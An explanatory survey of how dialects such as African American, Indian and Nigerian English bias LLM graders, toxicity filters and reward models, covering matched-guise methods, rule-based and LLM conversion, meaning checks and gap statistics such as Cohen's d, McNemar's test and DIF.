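# Dialect and regional English as a source of error in language model judgments

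## What would it mean for a model to judge a dialect wrongly?

Language models now grade school work, filter posts, sort documents and score the output of other models. Dialect error is a change in one of these judgments caused by the text's variety of English rather than by anything the judgment is meant to measure. Most research on it compares African American English (AAE), the variety that many Black Americans use, with Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools teach and US publishers normally print. A smaller body of work covers Indian, Nigerian, Singapore and other Englishes.

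A student on ASSISTments, a US homework platform, once explained an answer like this: "The zero's didn't have no effect on the mean, so they were irrelevant." In *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues copied the answer and changed "no" to "any". The original has a double negative, a feature of AAE that many white Southerners share, and the copy has the SAE form. Two texts like these, which mean the same thing in two varieties, make a matched pair.

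A mathematics grader should give both versions the same mark. That mark should depend on the problem, since adding zeros to a set of numbers usually changes the mean, and not on whether the writer used "no" or "any". A toxicity filter should let both through. A reward model scores responses so that developers can train another model on the scores. If the score measures correctness, both versions should get the same one, but if the user asked for polished SAE, the SAE version should score higher.

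### What a variety is, and what it isn't

A variety, or dialect, is a form of a language shared by a region or social group, with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and spelling habits. Everyone speaks at least one, including speakers of SAE, as the linguist Rickford points out in *Suite for Ebony and Phonics* (1997). *eWAVE 3.0* (Kortmann, Lunkenheimer and Ehret), an online atlas of English grammar, covers 77 varieties of English.

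The key word in the definition is "regular". AAE speakers follow rules when they leave out "is" and "are", though it looks careless to an outsider. Pullum, in *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*, explains that the verb stays if it is stressed, negative or in the past tense, if its subject is "I", or if it comes at the end of a phrase or the start of a clause. So "you ready" is grammatical in AAE, but "I your puppet" is not, and someone who dropped the verb everywhere would make mistakes in AAE. Pronunciation also follows rules. Rickford notes that AAE speakers can drop the last consonant of "test" or "hand" but not of "pant", because the rule applies only when the vocal cords vibrate for both final consonants or for neither.

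Linguists broadly agree that AAE is rule-governed. After the school board in Oakland, California, was ridiculed for recognizing AAE under the name "Ebonics", members of the Linguistic Society of America voted for a statement on the matter. The *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) describes AAE as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and rejects the labels "slang" and "broken English".

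A dialect marker is a word, spelling or grammatical form that signals a variety. AAE markers include the missing "is", the "didn't have no" of the student's answer, which linguists call negative concord, and habitual "be". "He be running" means that he usually runs, while "he running" means that he is running now. Speakers of Indian English put "only" after the word they want to stress ("I was there yesterday only"), use "isn't it" as an all-purpose question tag, and say "he is having a television". These three features are among the 22 that Demszky, Sharma and colleagues trained models to detect in *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (2020). *Nigerian English* (Ugwuanyi and Aboh, 2025) gives the examples "although she is competent, but I will not vote for her", "we discussed about her proposal" and "on seat" (in one's office). *Teaching unit 16* (Queen Mary University of London, 2020)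 covers Colloquial Singapore English, whose speakers add particles such as "lah" for solidarity, emphasis or impatience, mark the past with "already", and use "got" for "there is".

Few markers belong to only one variety. "Furnitures" appears on both Ugwuanyi and Aboh's Nigerian list and the Indian list in Khan's *World Englishes in U.S. Classrooms*, a San José State University guide for instructors. Singapore English and AAE speakers both drop "be", but they follow different rules.

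Slang and register can both look like dialect in writing. Slang is only vocabulary, and most of it is short-lived. Rickford's examples are "chillin" and "homey", whereas "ashy", which describes dry skin, is an AAE word that people of all ages use. Register is the style a person picks for a situation, and every variety has more than one. In the Queen Mary transcript, the Singapore speakers shift towards standard English partway through, which is decent evidence that their colloquial forms weren't failed attempts at the standard ones. Nigerian English also has a formal register, which newspapers and government use.

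Typing errors follow no grammar. The apostrophe in "zero's" is a spelling error, and Siedahmed and colleagues left it in both versions. Some cases are hard to classify, such as another student's "hudred" for "hundred", which may be a slip or may, they suggest, reflect a pronunciation.

Learner English is the English of someone still acquiring the language, and its unusual forms tend to fade as the learner improves, while those of a settled variety persist. Ugwuanyi and Aboh class "furnitures" as Nigerian English and not learner English because the great majority of Nigerians use such forms and they are accepted in official settings. The distinction is less clear than this suggests, because Nigerians vary a lot in how well they know English, some scholars have treated the features as errors to get rid of, and "English" in Nigerian government policy still means British English.

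A pidgin is a mixed language that people without a common language use to communicate. It has a simpler grammar than the languages it draws on and no native speakers. A creole, in the traditional definition, is a pidgin that has gained native speakers. Linguists still argue about whether AAE has a creole ancestor, but they class AAE today as a dialect of English. Nigerian Pidgin is a different language from Nigerian English, although models sometimes mix the two. Despite its name, Nigerian Pidgin has native speakers. According to APiCS Online's *Structure dataset 17*, families in the cities of Warri and Sapele have spoken it as a mother tongue for generations.

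### Classifiers, LLM judges and reward models

A classifier sorts text into categories. To build a toxicity filter, developers collect posts, have people label each one toxic or harmless, and train a model until its output mostly matches the labels. The training data includes the labels but not the reasons people chose them. For a new post, the model returns a number, such as 0.8, and the platform hides any post that scores above a cutoff it chooses.

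An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to score, rank or label text. It can score one text at a time (pointwise) or compare two (pairwise). Siedahmed and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a mathematics problem, a rubric from 0 to 4 and a student's answer, and asked only for a score. They did not train the model further, so its treatment of dialect depended on the wording of the prompt and on what it had already learned.

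A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers train the reward model to score that one higher. They then use the scores to train a second model, which learns to avoid whatever scores badly. If the reward model scores AAE too low, the second model learns to avoid AAE. The scores also reflect the annotators' tastes, and Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rejected Dialects* that there is little public information about who annotated most of these datasets.

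### How standard form could stand in for quality

Misgeneralization is when a model learns a rule that fits its training examples but isn't the one its developers intended, and then applies it to new cases. Suppose a grader learns from ten thousand marked essays. The strong ones are nearly all in SAE, and unfamiliar verb forms appear mostly in weak ones, because students who struggle with writing also make grammatical errors. On that data, "reward good reasoning" and "reward standard grammar" give almost the same marks, so training does little to favor the intended rule. The two rules would give different marks to a well-reasoned essay in AAE, but the training set had hardly any of those. A toxicity filter could similarly learn to treat standard grammar as a sign that a text is harmless.

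That account is hypothetical, and two findings make it plausible but don't prove it. Reward models do learn shortcuts of this sort. Mire and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models relied on the length of a response. Dialect form also seems easy to learn from few examples. Demszky and colleagues trained a classifier on roughly five contrasting sentence pairs per feature, and across ten grammatical features of Indian English it scored 0.848 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The comparison is limited because their model had explicit labels for dialect, which a grader wouldn't have.

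A low score for AAE text could also have other explanations. Mire and colleagues note that people who don't speak AAE often hear it as obscene or offensive. If annotators labelled harmless AAE posts toxic for that reason, a filter that flags AAE has generalized correctly from bad labels. Or the model may have been trained on too little AAE to interpret it well.

Ordinary test scores can miss the problem entirely, mainly because the tests are in SAE. Mire and colleagues ran a dialect detector over RewardBench, a common benchmark for reward models, and found few features of AAE. In *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, Ugwuanyi (2026) similarly criticizes GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older general benchmarks, for covering a narrow range of American English.

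Adding some dialect to the test set doesn't necessarily help, because the average can swamp it. Take an imaginary filter that gets 90% of SAE posts right and 70% of AAE posts, and let AAE make up 2% of the test:

0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.896

Overall accuracy is 89.6%. That is only 0.4 points short of 90%, so the drop is easy to overlook, but the filter makes three times as many errors per post for AAE writers as for other writers. Labels can also hide this kind of error. Siedahmed and colleagues warn that human scores are probably biased against nonstandard dialects. If so, a model that copies the bias gets credit for agreeing with the humans.

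### When dialect should count

Dialect can sometimes be a legitimate part of what a judge scores. In educational testing, the construct is whatever a test's designers want to measure, and a feature is construct-relevant if it belongs to that. Spelling, for example, is construct-relevant in a spelling test but not in a mathematics test. To check a matched pair, an evaluator can write down what the score should measure and ask whether a reader fluent in both varieties, scoring only that, would score the two texts differently. If not, any dialect gap, meaning any difference between the model's judgments of the two texts, is error.

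Some tasks pass the check easily, such as testing formal written SAE or editing a manuscript for a US journal, where "colour" should become "color" and the Indian English "prepone" should become "move to an earlier date". Teaching Standard English also passes. The Linguistic Society of America, in its resolution defending AAE, also acknowledges that Standard English is worth acquiring. Rickford describes a course at Aurora University, outside Chicago, that drilled African American students on the contrasts between the two. After eleven weeks they used 59% fewer AAE features in their Standard English writing, while a group taught conventionally used 8.5% more. A model counting those features would need to be sensitive to dialect.

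Mathematics fails the check. Siedahmed and colleagues call grammatical differences "math-irrelevant" and worry about small deductions adding up. A loss of 0.2 on each of 25 four-point problems comes to five points out of a hundred. (GPT-4o, in their experiment, showed no significant difference between the original answers and the edited ones.)

The cases in between are less clear. "Formal English" isn't the same as SAE, so a judge with a rubric for formal style that marks down "we discussed about the proposal" in a Nigerian civil service memo is applying a foreign norm that isn't in the rubric. It can also be unclear what a reward model is supposed to measure, such as whether a helpful reply to a question in AAE should be in AAE or SAE. Mire and colleagues leave that open and think researchers need to work it out with AAE speakers, which seems right.

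### Misreading, marking down, and judging the writer

A model judge can misunderstand the text. Rickford once gave 25 Black and 25 white Americans the sentence "She BIN married", with stress on "BIN", and asked whether the woman was still married. The stressed "BIN" means that she is, and has been for a long time. 23 of the Black respondents and 8 of the white respondents answered correctly. Ordinary spelling doesn't show the stress, so a model reading the sentence would have less information than they did. Differences in meaning can be less obvious in Indian English, where "I have a doubt" means "I have a question", as Khan explains. A model that took it for skepticism would respond to a concern the speaker hadn't expressed.

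A judge can also understand the text and score it lower anyway. For example, a grader might correctly restate the point of "didn't have no effect on the mean" but still take off a mark. The distinction matters for fixing the model, because training on more AAE might well fix misunderstanding, but it is less clear why it would help a model that already reads the sentence correctly.

A judge can also draw conclusions about the writer. In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham posted that the word "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Nigerians and others replied that they had learned such words at school. Ugwuanyi, who recounts the dispute, found that "delve into" became nearly three times as common in a corpus of online news in 2023, so the suspicion had some basis. But Nigeria was not among the countries that used the phrase most, which weakens the popular claim that Nigerian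 annotators had passed it on to ChatGPT. Graham is human, but a model that screens job applications could make the same kind of inference about authorship, education or race, even if it understood every word.

These failures can be hard to tell apart from the outside. When Mire and colleagues gave one reward model the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", it correctly preferred a refusal to a reply that gave the PIN as "1234". They then used a rule-based program to convert the prompt and both replies into AAE, so that the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", and the model preferred "1234". The two scores alone don't show whether the model misunderstood the question or read everything correctly and scored the refusal lower for its grammar.

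## How is the effect of dialect separated from the effect of content?

Suppose a model gives essays in AAE lower marks on average than essays in SAE. Dialect might be the reason, but different people wrote the two sets of essays, and they may have gone to different schools, picked different topics or had different amounts of time. The averages don't show which of these differences mattered. To test the effect of dialect, researchers keep the content the same and change only the dialect, an idea they took from studies of how people react to voices.

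### From voices to texts

The matched-guise method separates the effect of language from the effects of voice and content by having the same people read the same passage in both languages. Lambert, Hodgson, Gardner and Fillenbaum used it in an experiment on attitudes to English and French in Canada, published in 1960. Asking people directly what they think of a group works poorly because many give the answer they think is acceptable, and so does playing them one English speaker and one French speaker, because one might have a nicer voice. Soukup's *On matching speaker (dis)guises* quotes the team's procedure. They translated a two-and-a-half-minute passage of philosophical French prose into fluent English and recorded four bilingual men reading both versions. Schiffman explains that the speakers had to pass as native in both languages. Listeners rated the recordings without knowing that they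 heard each man twice. If they thought less of a man when he spoke French, the reason had to be the language, because the voice and the passage were the same.

Hofmann and colleagues adapted the matched guise technique to text in 2024. They gave language models a sentence that began "A person who says", followed by a tweet in African American English or Standard American English, and looked at which traits the models attached to that person. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues instead asked models for scores from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness.

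Some of this is easier with text than with speech, because there is no voice to hold constant and a model given each version in a separate prompt has no access to the other. Putting both versions in one prompt reveals that dialect is being tested, because the two texts differ in little else. Kondapally and colleagues tested both arrangements for this reason.

Dialect is hard to separate from content in writing because a writer, unlike a speaker changing accent, can't switch to another variety of English without changing words or spellings. Those changes may also affect the text's meaning, tone or politeness. The result therefore depends heavily on how researchers make the matched pairs, which they do in four main ways.

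### Rewriting by people

The pairs that come up most often are the ones Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020) made for *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*. They started with TwitterAAE, a collection that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had built using tweets from mostly Black neighborhoods. Groenwold and Ou's team kept tweets of at least 15 words that the collection's statistical model linked to AAE with at least 99.9% confidence, removed hashtags and emoji, and paid crowd workers in the United States to rewrite them in SAE, producing 2,019 pairs.

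The main attraction of these pairs is that the AAE half is real. A person can also carry over vocabulary and implied meaning that a program would miss. But Groenwold and colleagues chose the workers by location and approval rating, not by whether they knew AAE, and they acknowledge that people who don't speak AAE often misunderstand it. When they had 156 pairs checked, native speakers of AAE judged 90% equivalent in intent, and people who switch between the two varieties judged 95% equivalent. If 90% holds for the whole set, about 200 of the 2,019 pairs differ in intent.

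Rewriters also tidy the text. Workers had to expand acronyms, so one half of a pair may be a hurried tweet and the other a carefully edited sentence. They also had to replace the n-word but keep other swear words that aren't specific to AAE, so a toxicity filter that flags only the AAE half might be responding to that one word rather than to the grammar. Hofmann and colleagues, Mire and colleagues, and Kondapally and colleagues all reused these pairs, so their studies have the same problems.

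Hiring rewriters who speak African American English helps keep the content the same, but their versions can still change the meaning. Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023) used such rewriters for 346 texts in *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*. One text was "Moms always buyin groceries like they preparing for a nuclear winter." The human rewriter changed "Moms" to "Mam", and that version scored 2 for preserving the meaning. A version by the small model Flan-T5, which kept "Moms", scored 5. GPT-4's version scored 2 for meaning and 2 for tone.

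### Conversion by rule

A program can also convert sentences into dialect. *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) turns linguists' descriptions of AAE into rules for 11 features. The program labels each word's part of speech and grammatical relations, then looks for places to apply the rules. The rule for negative concord needs a negated verb with an indefinite object, so "He doesn't have a camera" can become "He don't have no camera", but the rule doesn't apply to "He doesn't have the camera". *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to 50 dialects and to 189 of the 235 features in the eWAVE atlas. It applies a feature every time if the atlas lists it as obligatory, 60% of the time if it is neither pervasive nor rare, and 30% of the time if it is rare.

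A researcher who uses rules to convert text into a dialect knows exactly what changed and can switch features on and off. They can also convert a whole benchmark and keep its answer key, as long as the rules preserve meaning.

The most obvious distortion is the density of dialect features. VALUE applies its rules wherever they fit, while real speakers use more or fewer features of African American English depending on who they are talking to. Ziems, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the result may appear exaggerated. Dense conversion also lets errors accumulate. If each change is right 95% of the time and a sentence gets five of them, the whole sentence is right only about 77% of the time (0.95^5). Errors seem to have accumulated in roughly this way in *Multi-VALUE*, where speakers accepted only 66.1% of the conversions into Indian English, even though every rule that speakers checked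 was at least 81% accurate and most were above 95%. The acceptance rate was 82.7% for Chicano English, which needs fewer changes.

Vocabulary is also a problem. Multi-VALUE leaves it out because no general rule covers it. VALUE has a list of 1,988 word pairs, extracted automatically from tweets and filtered by hand. The list turns "arguing" into "beefing" and "huge" into "bigass", so anyone who wants to test grammar alone has to switch it off. When people write, they don't always use the spellings that linguists invented for transcribing speech. AAE speakers who checked VALUE's output, for example, objected to "dey" for "there are".

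These faults could make the dialect gap look too big or too small. Ziems, Held and colleagues tested the model BERT on reading questions. It scored 77.2 on SAE questions, 70.8 on questions that the program had converted into Indian English, and 72.3 after speakers had corrected the conversions. The uncorrected text therefore overstated the drop by about 30% (6.4 points instead of 4.9), though the corrected questions weren't a fully independent standard, because the speakers edited the program's output instead of writing their own. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), however, cites two other benchmarks as evidence that artificial AAE understates the effect of real AAE. Both findings could be true, since rule-based text has too much dialect grammar and too little of the dialect's other features.

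The choice between converted and human-written pairs can reverse a result. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on both kinds. All 17 scored SAE higher on average with rule-converted text, but 11 scored AAE higher with human-written pairs, mostly by a small margin. The comparison is imperfect because the converted texts were benchmark responses and the human-written ones were mostly tweets, scored without a prompt. Still, the difference is a good reason not to trust a finding that rests on one source of pairs.

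### Conversion by a language model

Using a language model to convert text into a dialect takes the least work and is the most flexible option, because nobody has to write rules for it. Early systems weren't reliable. Ziems, Chen and colleagues tried one from 2020 and found that its output was more varied than their own but invented some details and dropped others.

Newer models do better, at least in how realistic their text seems. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) reports that AAE speakers rated its converter's sentences 7.97 out of 10 for realism, against 7.62 for an earlier LLM-based converter. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how the same raters would score real AAE sentences. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) has a more informative design because it collected Black Americans' judgments of both human-written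 and LLM-written texts.

When a language model converts text into a dialect, it can also add slang, which makes the effect of dialect harder to isolate. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to convert 4,616 prompts for image generators into five dialects, including African American English (AAE). A "dynamic jump trick" on a skateboard became "a sick jump trick and stuff", and a boy's "exhausted" face became "tired as hell". Neither "and stuff" nor "as hell" belongs to AAE grammar, and many Americans who don't speak AAE use both. If a filter scores the "tired as hell" version as more toxic than the original, the swearing alone could explain the difference.

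*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an informal writing style has severe and consistent effects on the grades LLMs give essays, using changes such as "u gotta take away 5" that are not specific to dialect. A gap measured on LLM-converted text may therefore be due to dialect, informality or both.

A less visible problem is that converters sometimes refuse to rewrite harmful text. Kim and colleagues kept only the prompts that GPT-5.4 converted into all five dialects. The prompts it refused were probably among the most harmful, so the remaining set is likely milder than what a filter would receive in use.

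Converting AAE into SAE instead avoids some of these problems. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* starts with 17,479 real AAE tweets and uses Gemini 3 Flash to produce the SAE versions. Because the AAE is real, the converter can't load it with slang. It can still make the SAE too polished, in which case the two versions would differ in formality as well as dialect.

### Changing one feature in real writing

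The smallest possible intervention is to edit one feature of something a person really wrote and leave the rest unchanged, as Siedahmed and colleagues did with "didn't have no effect" in the student's mathematics answer. If the two versions get different marks, and the difference recurs each time the grader rescores them, the edit is the only available explanation.

However, the method tests very little dialect at a time. A grader might ignore one double negative and still mark down an essay with twenty AAE features, so finding no effect for one feature doesn't rule out an effect for many. The edited text can also mix dialects, with SAE negation in otherwise AAE grammar. The researcher also needs writing that already contains the feature, and such writing can be scarce among school answers.

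Researchers can use the same logic on artificial text to find out which features matter. Ziems, Chen and colleagues took sentence pairs for which a model had correctly judged whether one sentence followed from the other, inserted a single AAE feature, and counted how often the answer became wrong:

error rate for a feature = answers that became wrong / answers that were right before the edit

Negative concord made 6.88% of 625 correct answers wrong, and dropping verb endings ("she study") did the same to 2.88% of 1,526. Negative inversion, as in "won't nothing be enough", had the highest rate, 9.09%, but that was one error in 11 answers. The test starts only from correct answers, so it can't show whether an edit would correct a wrong one. Rewording the sentences within Standard American English would probably have made some answers wrong too, and without that comparison it is hard to know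 how much of the 6.88% comes from dialect.

### Checking that the meaning survived

Every method requires someone to check the pairs, and asking speakers is the most direct way. The result depends on what they rate, because a sentence can be grammatical but change the meaning, or keep the meaning but sound unnatural. Mire and colleagues used the PhonATe tool to add respelled words to their AAE text. Speakers had earlier rated the tool's output 4.69 out of 5 for meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

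Raters also disagree with each other. For VALUE, three AAE speakers judged each of 2,556 sentences. Depending on the rule, a majority accepted 91% to 98% of the changes, but all three accepted only 58% to 85%. When the team talked to the raters, it found that they disagreed mostly about whether a sentence would be awkward to say in certain settings and less about the grammar, so it began asking about the two separately. A dialect can also have very few raters. Only one of Multi-VALUE's 72 annotators spoke urban AAE.

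*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports 91.3% for semantic equivalence. This is the share of examples on which all three raters gave the same verdict, not the share of pairs that were equivalent.

Back-translation is a cheaper check. A second model converts the dialect text back into SAE, and the researcher compares the result with the original. Because both texts are in SAE, an automatic scorer's dialect bias can't affect the comparison. When Kim and colleagues did this for 23,067 prompts, a content-matching model found the same content in 98.46% of pairs, and OpenAI's moderation filter made the same decision on both texts in 98.9%.

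The round trip can miss systematic changes in the forward conversion, although Kim and colleagues argue that any such change would have shown up. If the converter turns "exhausted" into "tired as hell" and the second model turns it back into "exhausted", the result matches the original, but the dialect version that went to the filter still contained the extra slang.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* uses the round trip differently. Each AAE tweet goes into SAE and back into AAE, which gives two AAE versions and one SAE version. A model then labels the sentiment of all three. The paper's measure, conditional dialect group invariance (cDGI), uses only cases where the two AAE versions got the same label and where speakers found the second one natural:

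cDGI = P(AAE label = SAE label, given that both AAE versions got the same label)

A cDGI of 1 would mean dialect never changed the label. Six models scored from 0.525 to 0.866, and between 82% and 95% of the disagreement found without the condition remained. The paper concludes that translation drift explains little of the gap, which seems fair if drift means random changes in meaning. The measure is less convincing for models that are erratic in general. Llama-3.1-70B gave 19% of the tweets the same label in the original and in SAE but a different one in the second AAE version, so some of its disagreement would presumably appear between any two wordings. Comparing its labels for two SAE paraphrases of each tweet would have shown how much.

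Embedding similarity needs no second translation. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

similarity(x, y) = (x · y) / (length of x × length of y)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, computed it for Multi-VALUE's conversions into five dialects, and the average was above 0.98 for each dialect. The human-rewritten pairs of Groenwold and colleagues averaged 0.92. Both sets scored well above pairs of unrelated documents, which averaged 0.41.

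But the score reflects shared wording as well as shared meaning. Yang also scored damaged and translated copies of the SAE texts. Copies with randomly swapped letters scored 0.956, higher than the human rewrites, though swapping letters adds nothing to the meaning. Translations scored between 0.534 and 0.872, even though a decent translation keeps the meaning. Rule-based conversion leaves most words alone, so it would score high almost regardless of whether it kept the meaning, and a missed negation might barely lower the score. I would read the programs' 0.98 against the human rewrites' 0.92 as a sign that people change more words, not as evidence that programs preserve meaning better.

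Low similarity values are more informative. Kim and colleagues used a different embedding model, CLIP, and compared each conversion with a baseline, the similarity of two different SAE prompts from the same category. For harmless prompts in Chicano English, which produced the largest increase in false flags in their audit, the similarity was 0.61 against a baseline of 0.56. By this measure, the converted prompts were barely more similar to their originals than two different prompts of the same kind are to each other. Their content-matching model gave a more reassuring result, classifying 93.2% of those pairs as having the same content after back-translation, though that was its lowest figure for any dialect.

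### Ruling out noise

A model trained on clean SAE might make errors on any text that looks unfamiliar. If so, badly typed SAE would cause the same errors as AAE, and the problem would have little to do with dialect. The natural control is to add typos to the SAE text and see whether the score moves as much as it does for AAE. The typos have to change the text as much as the AAE version does, since one typo changes a sentence much less than rewriting it.

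Kim and colleagues matched it with CLIP. For each pair, they measured the similarity between the SAE prompt and its dialect version. A program then added random typos to the SAE prompt, raising or lowering the number until the damaged copy was about as far from the original as the dialect version was. They repeated this with five sets of typos and calculated what they call the bias gap:

bias gap = (dialect rate − SAE rate) − (typo rate − SAE rate)

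Suppose a filter flags 10% of harmless prompts in Standard American English (SAE), 25% in dialect and 13% with typos. The dialect shift is 15 points and the typo shift is 3, so the bias gap, the difference between them, is 12 points. In the real audit, dialect changed the flag rates of two of the three filters far more than typos did for several varieties, which is decent evidence that strange text does not all have the same effect.

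The control has weaknesses. The SAE rate cancels out of the formula, which leaves the dialect rate minus the typo rate. So if typos lower the rate, the bias gap grows even when dialect has very little effect. With harmful prompts in Jamaican English, for example, one filter's detection rate rose by 1.6 points, but the bias gap was 8.2. Typos can lower the rate because they damage the words a filter relies on. The toxicity score of one prompt about a "grotesque, fleshy monster" fell from 0.77 to 0.13 when typos turned the adjectives into "grotgsque, flesy". Two texts can also be equally far from the original in CLIP's vectors but not in the filter's.

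In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) controlled for perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. They added misspellings to reasoning problems in Standard American English (SAE) until the problems were at least as hard to predict as versions written by speakers of African American English (AAE). The larger models did worse on the AAE versions than on misspelled SAE of similar perplexity. People wrote the AAE versions, so the result can't be due to slang added by an LLM converting the problems into AAE.

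The effect of ordinary spelling mistakes seems to depend on the system, so a control run on one grader doesn't establish how they affect another. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026) cites several studies in which spelling and minor grammar errors had little effect on scorers trained for a particular task, but describes the evidence on LLMs as less settled.

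Neither kind of typo control accounts for informality. A researcher would also need a third version of each text, written in SAE but as casual as the dialect version, with the same "as hell" and "and stuff". If the casual SAE and AAE versions got the same score, the original gap would be due to register.

### Measuring the gap in scores

Once the pairs are good enough, the researcher has to boil down thousands of scores to a few numbers. For one matched pair, let g be the score of the SAE version minus the score of the AAE version, so that a positive g means SAE scored higher. (Some papers, including Kim and colleagues', subtract the other way round.) With N pairs, the simplest summary is the average:

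mean gap = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

The mean gap shows which variety does better overall, but opposite gaps cancel. Suppose a grader gives one essay 3 in SAE and 2 in AAE, and another essay 2 in SAE and 3 in AAE. The gaps are +1 and −1:

mean gap = (1 − 1) / 2 = 0

The average suggests that dialect makes no difference, though both students' marks depended on it. Kondapally and colleagues therefore also report the counterfactual fairness gap, which ignores the signs:

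counterfactual fairness gap = (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_N|) / N

For the two essays it is (1 + 1) / 2 = 1. (Kondapally and colleagues normalize theirs, so their values aren't in raw points.)

The drawback is that random noise never cancels out either. A grader whose scores vary by a point from one run to the next would have a gap above zero even if dialect had no effect on it. Kondapally and colleagues reduce the noise by scoring each tweet five times and taking the most common score, but they prematurely treat any gap above zero as a sign of bias. A fairer baseline than zero is the gap between two scores for the same text.

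Paired Cohen's d compares the mean gap with how much the gaps vary:

d = mean gap / standard deviation of the gaps

By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels describe how consistent a gap is and not how much it matters. Imagine a grader that marks out of 100. For half the pairs the two versions tie, and for the other half SAE gets 0.2 points more. The mean gap is 0.1, the standard deviation is also 0.1, and

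d = 0.1 / 0.1 = 1

That counts as a large effect, but no student would notice a tenth of a point. A mean gap of 5 points with a standard deviation of 25 gives a d of 0.2, which counts as small, although AAE writers lose 5 points on average. So a paper that reports d should also give the gap in points. Paired d isn't comparable with the more familiar version of Cohen's d, which divides by the standard deviation of the scores themselves. If essay scores in the first example had a standard deviation of 15, that version would give 0.1 / 15, or less than 0.01.

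Statistical significance is different again. The usual test for paired scores, the paired t-test, uses

t = d × √N

and values above roughly 2 count as significant. With the 2,019 tweet pairs, a d of only 0.05 gives a t of about 2.2. In a large dataset, then, a significant result can be a tiny one.

A model can also give both versions the same score but assign that score a lower probability for one of them. Kondapally and colleagues measure this with Q, the average logarithm of the ratio of a score's probability for the AAE text to its probability for the SAE text. If a model gives a 4 with probability 0.9 for the SAE version and 0.6 for the AAE version, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about −0.41, though the mean gap is zero. This difference would matter in a system that ranks candidates by confidence, but much less in one that uses only the final score.

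### Measuring decisions and rankings

Filters make yes-or-no decisions, so the relevant figures are rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful texts that a filter flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless ones:

ΔTPR = TPR in dialect − TPR in SAE

ΔFPR = FPR in dialect − FPR in SAE

Reporting only the true positive rate (TPR) or only the false positive rate (FPR) can mislead. If a filter flags both harmful and harmless text more often when it is written in African American English (AAE), both rates are higher for AAE, and the TPR alone makes the filter look more protective.

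McNemar's test shows whether a difference in rates is likely to be chance. It uses only the pairs on which the decision changed. If b is the number of texts flagged only in dialect and c the number flagged only in SAE, then

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If a filter flags 40 of 1,000 harmless posts only in AAE and 10 only in SAE, ΔFPR is 3 percentage points and χ² is 900 / 50 = 18, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. When b + c is below 25, Kim and colleagues use an exact version of the test. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel in this test. With 200 changes in each direction, χ² is zero even though 40% of the decisions depended on dialect.

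Testing many models raises the chance of a false positive. With 17 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is about 58%. To account for this, Mire and colleagues used the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold for the smallest p-values.

For reward models, the standard measure is pairwise accuracy, meaning how often the better of two responses gets the higher score. Researchers can calculate it separately for SAE and AAE and compare the two. It can miss a large dialect gap entirely. In this invented example, the model takes two points off everything in AAE:

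| Prompt | SAE, better response | SAE, worse response | AAE, better response | AAE, worse response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The better response scores higher in every pair, so pairwise accuracy is 100% in both varieties. But if a developer accepts only responses that score at least 7, all three of the better SAE responses pass and only one of the three better AAE responses does.

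The effect of such a shift depends on how the developer uses the scores. If training only compares responses in the same variety, subtracting two points from both changes nothing, but if it compares an AAE response with an SAE one, the AAE response has to be more than two points better to be preferred. An evaluation therefore needs the mean gap and the pass rates at the actual cutoff as well as the accuracy.

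### Comparing real essays without pairs

All of these measures need matched pairs, apart from pairwise accuracy and the rates themselves. Schools and companies mostly have something else, which is a pile of real texts by different people. Educational testing has a method for that situation, called differential item functioning (DIF). A test question shows DIF if people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of getting it right:

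P(correct, given ability and group A) ≠ P(correct, given ability and group B)

Assuncao (2026), in *Subgroup-Blind DIF Harness for LLM Judges*, proposes applying this to the grader instead of the question. Human ratings stand in for ability. The LLM judge scores every response without any information about the writer's group, and the evaluator adds the group labels only afterwards. A standard way to summarize the result is

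DIF = sum of wₖ × (Aₖ − Sₖ) / sum of wₖ

where Aₖ is the judge's average score for AAE responses that humans rated k, Sₖ is the same for SAE, and wₖ is the number of AAE responses with that rating.

For example, suppose humans rate 70 of 100 SAE essays and 40 of 100 AAE essays at 3, and the rest at 2. A judge that copies the human ratings exactly averages 2.7 for SAE and 2.4 for AAE. The raw difference is 0.3, but the DIF is zero because essays with the same human rating get the same score from the judge in both dialects. If the judge instead took half a point off every AAE essay, the DIF would be −0.5.

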